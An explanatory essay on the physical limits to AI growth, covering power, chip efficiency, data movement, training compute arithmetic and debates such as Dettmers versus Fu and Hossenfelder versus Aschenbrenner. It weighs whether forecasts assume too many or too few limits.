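# Physical limits in forecasts of AI: do analysts assume too many or too few?

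## The question and the kinds of physical limit

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on chips that a few factories make, housed in buildings that need a power supply. Anyone who forecasts what AI will be able to do in ten years therefore makes assumptions, stated or not, about how much power AI companies will have, how many chips they will have, and how much computation those chips will do per unit of energy.

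Forecasts often build these assumptions into a single growth rate. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) is a study by EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, with the research group Epoch AI. The computation used to train the largest AI models had grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, and the study extended that trend to 2030. On that path, the power needed for one training run rises from 100–150 megawatts in 2025 to more than 4 gigawatts in 2030. EPRI expects the growth to slow, "almost certainly by the 2030s", and treats the date as the open question.

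Critics can fault a forecast like this in two opposite ways. The forecaster may extend the trend past a real limit, such as a shortage of power plants or chips, without checking for it. Or a more cautious forecaster may flatten the trend at a limit that applies only to the machines of 2026 and that engineers will remove before the trend reaches it. Two critics can accept every number in a chart and still disagree about which numbers can change.

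### Units and terms

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. AI researchers count computation in FLOP and call the amount "compute". According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 FLOP. If every person on Earth did one step a second, the training would take about 400 million years.

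A joule is an amount of energy. A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is produced or used, and equals one joule per second. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy and power can run short separately. For example, a grid can produce ample energy over a year and still have no gigawatt to spare on a hot afternoon.

Training builds a model from data, and inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, or 2,160 joules, to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At that rate, one gigawatt would be enough to answer about 460,000 such messages a second. AI agents use substantially more energy because they take in more text and work on it for longer.

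Counting FLOP alone misses improvements in method. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with around a tenth of the compute used for Meta's older Llama 3 405B, and EPRI reports that V3 matched or beat the Llama model on standard tests. Researchers therefore also use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A method that needs half the FLOP for the same performance doubles effective compute, just as doubling the number of chips would. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) measures the remaining distance to the limits in effective compute and finds that they are very far off.

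The four quantities that matter fit in one line:

**effective compute = power × hardware efficiency × time × algorithmic efficiency**

Power is in joules per second, hardware efficiency in FLOP per joule and time in seconds, so the first three factors multiply to a number of FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency has no unit because it compares a method with a baseline, here today's methods, which have a value of 1. The equation is true by definition, so people dispute only how far each factor can rise. It covers only the amount of computing. What an AI system can do with a given amount also depends on other things, including the training data and, for work outside the computer, the speed of experiments and construction.

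### A one-gigawatt data centre

Sites of this size exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 for the computing equipment alone, excluding cooling. The example below assumes that the whole site, including cooling, draws one gigawatt, all of it for a single training run, though real operators need not use a site this way.

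Much of a site's power never reaches the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that, at peak operation, other parts inside the server multiply the power needed by 1.53, networking and management equipment outside it by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4. Together, these overheads mean the site draws 2.44 watts for each watt used by a GPU, so GPUs get about 40% of the power.

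For the chip, take NVIDIA's GB300. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists it at 5,000 trillion FLOP per second and 1,400 watts, which works out at about 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. That is the speed with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which are more exact, the chip does half as much. (NVIDIA prints figures twice as high for both, because it counts a mode that skips zeros.)

No chip sustains its rated speed throughout a training run, because it spends some of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The fraction of its rated speed that it achieves is called its utilisation. EPRI puts this at 30–40% for most large runs. In a DeepSeek-V3 training run that NVIDIA announced as a record, GB300 chips each delivered 1,648 trillion FLOP per second, about 33% of their 8-bit peak, and the run used only 256 chips. Utilisation can be much lower in ordinary practice. In *Instant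 GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) reviewed a collection of NVIDIA's own clusters and found an average of about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35–50% they consider healthy. One third is a reasonable estimate for a well-run project.

| Step | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Power entering the site | 1 gigawatt | 10^9 joules per second |
| Share reaching the GPUs | 40% | 4 × 10^8 joules per second, enough for about 286,000 chips |
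| Rated efficiency of the chip | 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second |
| Utilisation | one third | 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

The run would use 2.4 terawatt-hours of electricity. It would be about eight times the size of the run behind xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

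The estimate is accurate to within a factor of about two. It falls to 2.5 × 10^27 at the 20% utilisation of NVIDIA's clusters. But the assumed overheads may be too high. SemiAnalysis counts 2.12 kilowatts per GB300, including its share of the host processor, networking and cooling. Epoch AI's ratio implies 3.4 kilowatts, but it comes largely from specifications for the older GB200. At 2.12 kilowatts per chip, the same gigawatt powers about 470,000 chips and the total rises to 6.8 × 10^27.

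### What doubling each factor does

Doubling any factor doubles the total, to about 8 × 10^27. What it costs to get there differs a great deal.

Doubling power from one gigawatt to two means twice the chips and twice the electricity bill. Companies are doing this now. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment in 2028. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to a September 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page.

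Doubling hardware efficiency allows twice as much computation for the same electricity bill. Better chips are the main route, and EPRI finds that their efficiency has risen 26–40% a year, so a doubling takes two to three years. Advertised gains from a single generation can be larger. NVIDIA advertises 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second from a 100-megawatt site for its new Vera Rubin system, or 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule used by the site. Before accounting for utilisation, that is three to five times the GB300's figure, depending on whose estimate of overheads one uses. But the Vera Rubin figure is again for 8-bit numbers. Each Rubin chip is 3.5 times as fast as a GB300 chip at 8 bits and only 1.6 times as fast at 16, so a large part of the gain is available only for work that tolerates less precise arithmetic.

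Operators can also waste less computing capacity and power. On unchanged GB300 racks, better software made NVIDIA's training 1.5 times as fast in six months. But these gains are limited, because neither utilisation nor the GPUs' share of the power can exceed 100%. From the values in the table, utilisation can rise by at most a factor of 3, and the GPUs' share of the power by at most a factor of 2.5.

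Doubling a training run from 100 to 200 days on the same machines takes twice the energy but no more power. Developers have relied heavily on longer runs, which for the largest models have lengthened by around 50% a year since 2018 and now last more than 100 days. EPRI expects diminishing returns and competition to slow the trend, and Epoch AI has estimated when runs will stop getting longer. Chips and methods improve during a run, so past some length, a rival who starts later with better ones finishes ahead.

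Doubling algorithmic efficiency requires no extra power, chips or training time. The site still performs 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP, but the resulting model is as good as one trained with 8.2 × 10^27 FLOP using today's methods.

Since the factors multiply, growth in one can make up for a limit on another, and a ceiling on power caps effective compute only if the other three stop rising too. EPRI rearranges the same equation to forecast power. If compute grows fourfold a year while runs lengthen by 26% and chip efficiency improves by 40%, power has to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year. EPRI also warns that the factors affect each other, which applies to any use of the equation. A breakthrough in chip efficiency, for example, might lead companies to do more computing instead of using less power.

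### Four kinds of limit

People use the word "limit" for at least four different things.

A *law limit* follows from the laws of physics, and no technology can pass it. The standard example in computing is the Landauer limit, the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. Even a law limit applies only under certain conditions. Forethought points out that the Landauer limit covers only irreversible operations, so a computer that avoided erasing information could in principle release less heat.

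A *design limit* applies to one type of technology, and another type might exceed it. EPRI cites a 2023 estimate by Ho and colleagues that microprocessors of the present kind could become 50 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient, with a median of 200. At an improvement of 30% a year, they would reach the low end in about fifteen years. If the limit is there, further gains would depend on whether a different kind of chip is ready, which the estimate doesn't address.

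A *supply limit* is a limit on how fast plants, grids, chips and materials can be built or delivered. In the United States, the magazine Works in Progress finds that the problem is the queue to connect new data centres and power plants to the grid, rather than a shortage of energy. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005, and the wait later rose to 55 months.

The last kind of limit comes from *rules and public consent*. *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites polls in which 70 to 90% of Americans are sceptical of AI. The speaker doubts that they will readily pay perhaps a trillion dollars for a better grid, or accept nuclear plants near their homes, for a technology whose makers say it will take their jobs. Some places have already stopped people from building data centres, and lawsuits now challenge such moratoria as unconstitutional,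 according to a headline in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*

Many disputes about AI and physics come from mistaking one kind of limit for another. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* calls electricity a limit "far more physical in nature" than the old shortage of computing power, and harder to work around. This language would suit a law limit, but the article describes a supply limit, which might look different in a few years or in another country. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that electricity is the most acutely binding constraint on computing capacity in the United States.

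The opposite confusion is to use a distant physical limit to defend a near-term forecast. Forethought finds that chips could improve by a factor of about a million before they approach the Landauer limit. That number doesn't show that a forecast for 2028 is safe, because the forecast depends on how much improvement can be delivered by then. Forethought avoids this mistake: it sets aside regulation and other human constraints at the outset, and says that progress could slow long before it reaches the physical limits.

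One obstacle can involve several kinds of limit. The grid queue is a supply limit, but part of the wait is procedural, since grid operators must study each new connection before they allow it. A legislature could change that requirement without any new construction. A company that gets around one limit can also run into another. In Memphis, xAI installed its own gas turbines to power a data centre quickly. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, then spiked in the surrounding area. Pollution like this can lead neighbours to withdraw their consent.

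Analysts hold three broad views on this question. Some think physical limits are close, and that forecasters neglect them because they extend trends in computing without asking where the power, chips and materials will come from. Others think forecasters assume too many limits because they expect technology to stay the same, when better chips, better algorithms or a different kind of machine could remove the bottleneck. A third group accepts that the shortages are real but expects them to change dates and costs without setting a ceiling, because companies that can pay for the chips will find a way to pay for the power.

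## The case that physical limits are close and forecasts neglect them

Tim Dettmers made a detailed version of this case in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, works at the Allen Institute for AI, and specializes in quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model runs on less hardware. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do. Dettmers's definition also requires it to do physical work.

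His complaint is that people who forecast AGI treat computing as an abstract idea and never ask what the machines can physically do.

### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers begins with the claim that computation is physical. A processor has to move data from memory to the units that do the arithmetic. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient but help far less with moving the data. He gives the example of caches, the small memories close to the arithmetic units. Large caches are slower than small ones built with the same technology because the data has farther to travel. By his account, memory now fills almost the whole area of a chip. A manufacturer could easily build a chip rated at 10^19 FLOP per second, he says, but memory could not supply data fast enough to make that speed useful.

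He also proposes a general rule that linear progress needs exponential resources, so each further improvement of the same size takes several times the resources of the one before. Machines and materials take up space and interfere with one another, and most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones, so their benefits overlap. His example is particle physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have mostly ruled theories out.

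AI developers could afford to keep improving models under this rule as long as chips improved exponentially too. Suppose each equal step in a model's quality takes ten times the compute of the last. If chips provide ten times as much compute per dollar by the next step, the cost stays the same. If chips have stopped improving, a developer who spent $1 billion on one step must spend $10 billion on the next and $100 billion on the one after.

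Dettmers thinks chips have stopped improving in this sense. He says the performance of GPUs relative to their cost peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have added features that each give a one-time gain, such as circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory beside the chip, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects that going below 4 bits will only trade speed for memory savings, or the reverse. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack still help, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. He concludes that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", which means scaling would end between December 2026 and December 2027.

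He thinks even a superintelligent AI would need more and more resources for each improvement, and could not do much to speed up the development and manufacture of memory chips. He also considers the transformer, the design behind most language models, close to physically optimal.

Dettmers supports the argument with a comparison to the human brain. He believes the brain has reached its own energy limit, because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains and her body could not supply larger ones. This comparison is the weakest part of the essay. A brain runs on about 20 watts because a body can digest only so much food, but a company that needs more power can build a second site. One gigawatt would run 50 million brains.

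Whether Dettmers's claim about chips holds depends on the measure. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* distinguishes two. The number of transistors that fit on a given area at the best available price stopped growing more than a decade ago, but the number available to buyers willing to pay any price was still growing exponentially. Dettmers's claim is about cost, so the first trend supports him, but AI companies have so far been willing to pay for the denser chips. With the present kind of transistor, even the second trend should end. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* assumes that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom, and on that assumption GPU performance levels off between 2027 and 2035.

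One-off features don't account for all the recent gains either. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) compared NVIDIA's Blackwell chips with the older H100 at running a DeepSeek model. At lower precision, each Blackwell chip read text 3.8 times as fast as an H100 and wrote it 4.8 times as fast. LMSYS's measurements imply gains of about 2.7 and 3.3 times at the older, higher precision, so lower precision explains a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. But a Blackwell chip in these racks can draw 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for an H100. Per watt of chip power, the gain without lower precision shrinks to between 1.6 and 1.9 times, and some of that comes from the faster links within the rack.

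### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published the standard energy figures in *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014). On the chips he described, multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching one 32-bit number from main memory took roughly 650 to 1,300 picojoules, or 175 to 350 times as much. Fetching it from a very small cache next to the arithmetic unit took about 5 picojoules, not much more than the multiplication.

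Most of the difference comes from distance. To send a bit, a chip has to charge a wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. When engineers shrink transistors, each multiplication needs less energy, but the memory is still a few centimetres away. So moving data takes a larger share of the energy in newer chips, unless their designers find ways to move less of it.

The same imbalance also slows chips down. NVIDIA's GB300 can do 5,000 trillion 8-bit FLOP per second, while its memory delivers about 8 trillion bytes per second. To stay busy, the chip has to do about 625 FLOP with every byte it fetches. When it serves a single user, it has to fetch all the weights (the numbers that make up the model) that it uses for each word or piece of a word the model writes, and it does just one multiplication and one addition with each weight. At one byte per weight, that is 2 FLOP per byte, so the chip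 runs at about 0.3% of its rated speed.

Operators get around this by serving many users together. If about 300 people are waiting for answers, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. That is why Dettmers says that large models run efficiently only for companies with many customers. Using 4-bit numbers also helps because it halves the data to be moved and speeds up the arithmetic.

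Training reuses each weight far more, since the chips process a great deal of text at once. But a large run spreads the work over many thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes a calculation by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph that present technology cannot efficiently train a model with more than about 2 × 10^28 FLOP within three months, because beyond that point the chips spend more time moving data than calculating.

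That is 40 times the size of the run behind Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025. If the largest runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year, they will reach that size in early 2028, soon after Dettmers's deadline. This is the best quantitative support for his view. But it is a design limit, and faster links between chips or training methods that exchange less data would raise it.

Power may allow larger runs than that. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that a network of data centres across the United States could support runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. Data movement would limit all but the smallest of these runs before electricity did.

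### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu answered Dettmers the same month with an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu teaches at the University of California San Diego and leads Together AI's work on kernels, the low-level programs that tell a GPU how to carry out an operation. The company's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his main points.

Fu first argues that developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Large training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of the chips' rated speed, and inference often uses less than 10%.

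These figures are plausible, and NVIDIA's average of about 20% across its own clusters agrees with the one for training. But the room for improvement is limited. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100%, which no one achieves, would multiply compute by five, equivalent to about 14 months of growth at 4.2-fold a year. Raising it to a more realistic 40% would be equivalent to about six months. Better utilisation is also a gain that works only once, much like the features on Dettmers's list. And low utilisation in inference is often a symptom of the problem Dettmers describes, since a chip that is waiting for memory counts as unused. Better kernels can reduce the waiting, but they can't recover all of that capacity.

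Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers. Dettmers had already counted 4-bit arithmetic as the last of the one-off features, but models don't benefit from a chip feature until developers learn to use it. Later results support Fu. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reports in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* that converting DeepSeek-R1 from 8 to 4 bits changes its scores only slightly. Its score fell from 85 to 84 on one test of knowledge and rose from 89 to 91 on a mathematics competition. The format also matters, since in one comparison a model trained in a rival 4-bit format needed 36% more text to match the quality of one trained in NVIDIA's. DeepSeek uses 4-bit numbers in its V4 model, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support*.

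Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, makes a larger claim in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. He argues that people can design models and chips to suit each other, and that the resulting doublings multiply to a factor of 100 (about seven doublings). His example is DeepSeek, which shaped parts of its model to fit NVIDIA's Hopper chips. As a result, the model runs poorly on Google's chips.

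Fu also argued that the models people were judging in December 2025 had been trained on older chips, and that results from clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had yet to appear. If he was right, the modest gains of 2025 were poor evidence of a plateau.

Finally, Fu says that AI is already useful, whatever happens to hardware, and Dettmers agrees. In their January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Fu said that AI agents could now help write GPU kernels, which he considers about the hardest programming there is. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. That month he also disclosed that an AI model had written more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from remarks he had dictated.

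Dettmers and Together AI are closer on hardware than their titles suggest. Together AI promises "the next order of magnitude" from better use of chips. Growth of 4.2-fold a year would use up that tenfold gain in about 19 months, within the one to two years that Dettmers allows. They disagree about what comes after that, and unused capacity and 4-bit arithmetic cannot resolve that disagreement.

### Dettmers's prediction after one year

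Dettmers made some claims about hardware and others about what AI would be able to do, and they have fared differently.

Dettmers wrote that the world had essentially seen the last generation of significant improvements in chips. As he would expect, much of the advance in Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, comes from low-precision arithmetic. Anderson (2026), in *The Reticle Limit*, is similarly skeptical of the industry's marketing. He reduces an advertised 30-fold gain between generations to about 18-fold by removing what he calls a one-time accounting trick, and puts the improvement in the hardware itself at 47%.

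Even so, a 47% gain per generation is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPUs will "no longer improve meaningfully", since two such generations more than double performance. Dettmers was right that the advertised figures exaggerate the trend, but he went too far in saying it had ended.

Fu had reason to be unimpressed by scaling in 2025. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) recounts how OpenAI released a massive new model in February 2025, announced its retirement in April and shut it down in July. A year later, the larger clusters that Fu was waiting for had arrived. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on what NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described as "100K+" Grace Blackwell units. Huang said that 400,000 GPUs would come next.

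Huang's wording is ambiguous, but 100,000 racks would mean 7.2 million GPUs, far more than anyone has described, so he probably meant 100,000 GPUs. If they ran for 100 days at a third of their rated 8-bit speed, training Astra took about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times as much as Grok 4. That is somewhat below the trend, but the run's length and the utilisation are guesses, so the shortfall means little. Scaling continued through the first of Dettmers's two years.

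The second year runs to December 2027, so his prediction could still come true. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates that Anthropic will grow from at least 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 10 gigawatts a year later. Dettmers will have been wrong about the date if companies build clusters at that pace and train larger models on them, but right about the mechanism if they have the chips and can't use them efficiently in a single training run.

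A lack of money could also slow the growth of compute, even without a physical limit. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum analysis, assumes that companies build $140 billion training systems in 2028 and then cannot raise their spending further. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold since 2022. It would then grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4-fold a year, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050. This scenario keeps Dettmers's point about rising costs but drops his claim that chips have stopped improving, so growth slows for decades instead of ending.

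His expectations about capability have been less accurate. In the essay he wrote that Google's Gemini model might signal a plateau, after which there would be no more meaningful improvements, but no plateau followed. The research organisation METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

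Dettmers (2026) writes in *dlab Open Source Week* that, in his own work, research that used to take a year now takes weeks and sometimes days. He asked an agent to pick a fresh problem in bioinformatics, a field he doesn't know well, and work on it using a machine in his lab. Within about two hours, the agent had tested the best heuristic method in the literature and found faults in the data researchers use to evaluate the problem, though it did not beat the best existing results overall.

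In the same post, he reports that his lab let an agent improve its software for Apple computers without supervision, and ended up running a 35-billion-parameter model with only 1.5 bits per weight, about a tenth of the usual memory. He also says a 125-billion-parameter model now runs on a desktop graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 1.5 bits for each weight. In December he had argued that even a superintelligence could not improve such software by much.

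These results do fit another part of his essay, where he warned that the leading companies' data centres could become a liability if better software let small groups run strong models cheaply. But that warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that digital computing is near its limits, because software can make expensive hardware unnecessary only if people can still get much more out of the hardware they already own.

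Around 2020, he had already written, in a forum comment posted as tim_dettmers, that computing would hit several hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years" and that models would not improve much after that. He allowed for a further hundredfold gain in capability, plus another factor of 10 to 100 from networks that scale better. GPT-3, the largest language model of that year, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took more than 1,500 times as much. The boundaries he listed, such as the size of atoms and the speed of light, are real, but he was wrong about how soon they would stop progress.

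The statement in Dettmers's title has no date, and the past year could not have refuted it. The Next Web reports on the claim that Astra is already AGI, which Huang made more firmly than OpenAI did. Dettmers's definition requires AGI to do physical work as well, so Astra does not qualify, whatever it can do on a computer.

### Hossenfelder on power, data and factories

In his essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by 2027, followed by an "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves itself and transforms science and industry within years. In *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder agrees that AI will soon outsmart people, but disputes what he expects to happen afterwards because she thinks he underestimates two limits, energy and data.

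Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced models to run on 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030. He considered even 100 gigawatts "surprisingly doable" with about 1,200 new natural gas wells. Hossenfelder replies that the 10 gigawatts for 2028 alone would require about ten new power plants.

So far the record supports Hossenfelder's doubts about Aschenbrenner's dates. If the largest site's capacity doubles every ten months from about one gigawatt at New Carlisle in November 2026, it will reach 10 gigawatts in the second half of 2029 and 100 gigawatts in 2032, one to two years later than Aschenbrenner predicted. Hossenfelder would say that this extrapolation repeats his mistake, because every doubling requires more turbines, transformers and permits than the last. She has a point, since nobody has yet shown that the supply chain can deliver the later doublings.

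On data, she argues that AI companies have already used most of the text online, and that "a computer can't learn from what isn't there". She says models lack knowledge that people carry in their heads and information about properties of objects that no video shows.

For some kinds of work, developers have since found ways to create the missing data. Dettmers and his colleagues trained a coding agent this way in January 2026, starting with only 32 GPUs. They gave a model working code and falsely told it that the code contained a bug. The model searched the code, found things to improve, and produced a record of its search. The team generated a second attempt from a description of the first, compared the two, and used the records to train a smaller model. Hossenfelder's objection is stronger for data that no computer can produce, such as how a material behaves under a new kind of stress.

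Aschenbrenner proposed solving the shortage of data with robots, which would gather it from the real world and build factories to make more robots. Hossenfelder asks what they would build the factories from. Someone has to mine and transport the materials, and if robots do that too, someone has to build those robots first. A company can't expand production of one advanced product without expanding production of all its components. She adds that people have to approve plans, which is slow. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million just planning its next collider. She expects the robot revolution to take decades.

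That is a supply limit, and it is broader than the wait for a grid connection because it applies to the whole economy at once. But it doesn't show that the process takes decades. How long it takes depends on how fast each stage can grow while the others are growing too, which Hossenfelder doesn't estimate. She relies instead on past failures, such as Herbert Simon's forecast in 1960 that machines would do any human work within 20 years. Those failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are little help in identifying which physical step will be the slow one.

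### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, proposed a limit that more electricity could not remove. They claim to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, which means that the work required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could solve large cases.

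The proof concerns an imagined engineer who works in ideal conditions and can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with suitable responses. She must find, in a reasonable time, a program of limited size that responds suitably more often than chance, though the margin can be small. The proof shows that any method for doing this could also distinguish data that some small program predicts perfectly from data that no small program predicts better than chance. Computer scientists have shown that this second problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems that they believe no fast method can solve. If they are right, no method can do the engineer's task in a reasonable time.

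In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects to an assumption about the data in the proof by van Rooij and her colleagues. The proof requires a method to work for any pattern of situations and responses, including patterns constructed to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour is one highly structured pattern, and the proof does not show that it is among the hard ones.

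Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Its defenders would need a precise definition of "human-like" to say which patterns count. They would also have to consider the learning system itself, because every such system learns some patterns more easily than others. A system may do well on human behaviour even though it would fail on most mathematically possible patterns.

His objection succeeds because a theorem about the hardest possible data doesn't limit what a system can learn from the data people actually produce. Existing language models are evidence for this, since they predict human writing far better than chance after months of training.

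## The case that forecasts assume too many physical limits

Some analysts multiply the energy a task uses on today's computers by the amount of work people will want done in future, and conclude that no power grid could supply enough electricity. Critics object that this treats a limit of current computer designs as permanent.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, made an unusually clear calculation of this kind. They started from a supercomputer's simulation of 10 million neurons of a mammal's cortex, which drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of brain activity. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so they scaled the power up to 2.7 gigawatts. They also added a factor of 30,000 for the simulation's slowness. They concluded that computers are 2.7 × 10^13 times less efficient than a brain,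 which they put at 12 watts. (Their inputs give about a quarter of that ratio, which makes little difference at this scale.)

They then multiplied four numbers:

**power = 12 watts × inefficiency of computers × number of people to match × 3**

The 3 is there because a superintelligence should surpass people by about as much as people surpass chimpanzees. It would need about 8 × 10^24 watts, or 2% of the Sun's output, to outdo all 8 billion people, and about 10^15 watts, or about 800 times what all US power plants can generate, to outdo one person.

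If computers were as efficient as brains, the second number would be 1, and outdoing all of humanity would take 288 gigawatts, about a quarter of US generating capacity. The result therefore depends almost entirely on this second number, which describes present technology.

That number also describes present technology poorly. Stiefel and Coggan argue that any machine as intelligent as a brain must do as much computation, just as pulling a cart takes the same work whether a car or an ox does it. But they measured the energy needed to simulate a brain's biology in detail, which is like estimating a car's fuel use from the energy needed to simulate an ox's muscles. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. This is about a ten-thousandth of the power that Stiefel and Coggan's ratio implies for one human-level mind. They would reply that nothing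 running on those chips is truly intelligent. They also limit their conclusion to current computer designs, and think that machines built more like brains might escape it.

The case against these forecasts assumes that current designs, rather than the laws of physics, determine how much energy a task takes. The usual evidence for this is the human brain. The case also assumes that efficiency can improve a lot, which Forethought has tried to measure, and that engineers can make those improvements before the predicted power shortage. The last assumption is the hardest to support because it needs evidence about the speed of progress. Whether greater efficiency would reduce total power use is a separate question, since cheaper computing can lead people to do more of it.

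### The brain as an existence proof

A human brain uses about 20 watts, less than a millionth of what the largest supercomputer draws, according to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite the power of the whole body, about 100 watts, as proof that a general intelligence can run on about as much power as a large light bulb. They make this argument on a page called *But won't we run out of data*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book warning that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. They also argue that because people learn from far less data than AI models do, a shortage of text like the one Hossenfelder describes would last only until someone invents methods that need less.

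The brain's existence makes it hard to dispute that physics allows a machine with its abilities and energy use, but it reveals little about how to build one or what to make it from. A report on the brain's computing power from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, compares this to building a bridge. Someone who counts 100,000 bricks in an old bridge knows that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do. If the old bridge is steel and the new one will be brick, the builder must first work out how many bricks can replace a given amount of steel. Brains and chips differ at least as much as steel and brick, and nobody has shown that silicon can match a brain's energy use across everything a brain does.

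Yudkowsky and Soares add that people have usually succeeded when they put their best minds and resources into something they knew to be possible. Fusion power is one exception. The Sun proves that nuclear fusion releases energy, but after some seventy years of work no fusion plant sells electricity.

The 20-watt figure also leaves out the energy the brain uses to learn. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) compares the brain's 20 watts with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3. The first is the rate at which a brain uses energy while running, and the second is the total energy used to train a model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to such comparisons in February 2026. Altman said that training a human takes about 20 years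 of life and all the food eaten in that time.

At 100 watts, a person uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours of energy in their first 20 years. Training GPT-3 took at least 57 times as much, and a 100-day training run at a one-gigawatt site would use as much as 137,000 people do over those 20 years. But a company can copy a trained model without repeating the training. If the copies from the one-gigawatt run did the work of more than 137,000 people, training would use less energy per worker than growing up does.

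Altman also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. That evolution has already happened, but AI developers can't use the result because nobody understands the brain well enough to copy its design. They have to spend resources on their own search, including on experiments and failed models.

Altman proposed that a fair test would compare the energy a person and a trained model each use to answer a question, and said AI had "probably" already caught up. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but the arithmetic supports him for simple questions. In 2025, before GPT-5, he had put a ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what a brain uses in a minute. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message equals just under two minutes of brain use, and many people would need longer than that to write a useful reply.

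If Altman is right, though, the brain is an existence proof of more efficient computing only for tasks where chips still use more energy than a brain does. For questions that a chatbot already answers with as little energy, evidence that chips could improve further has to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of computing.

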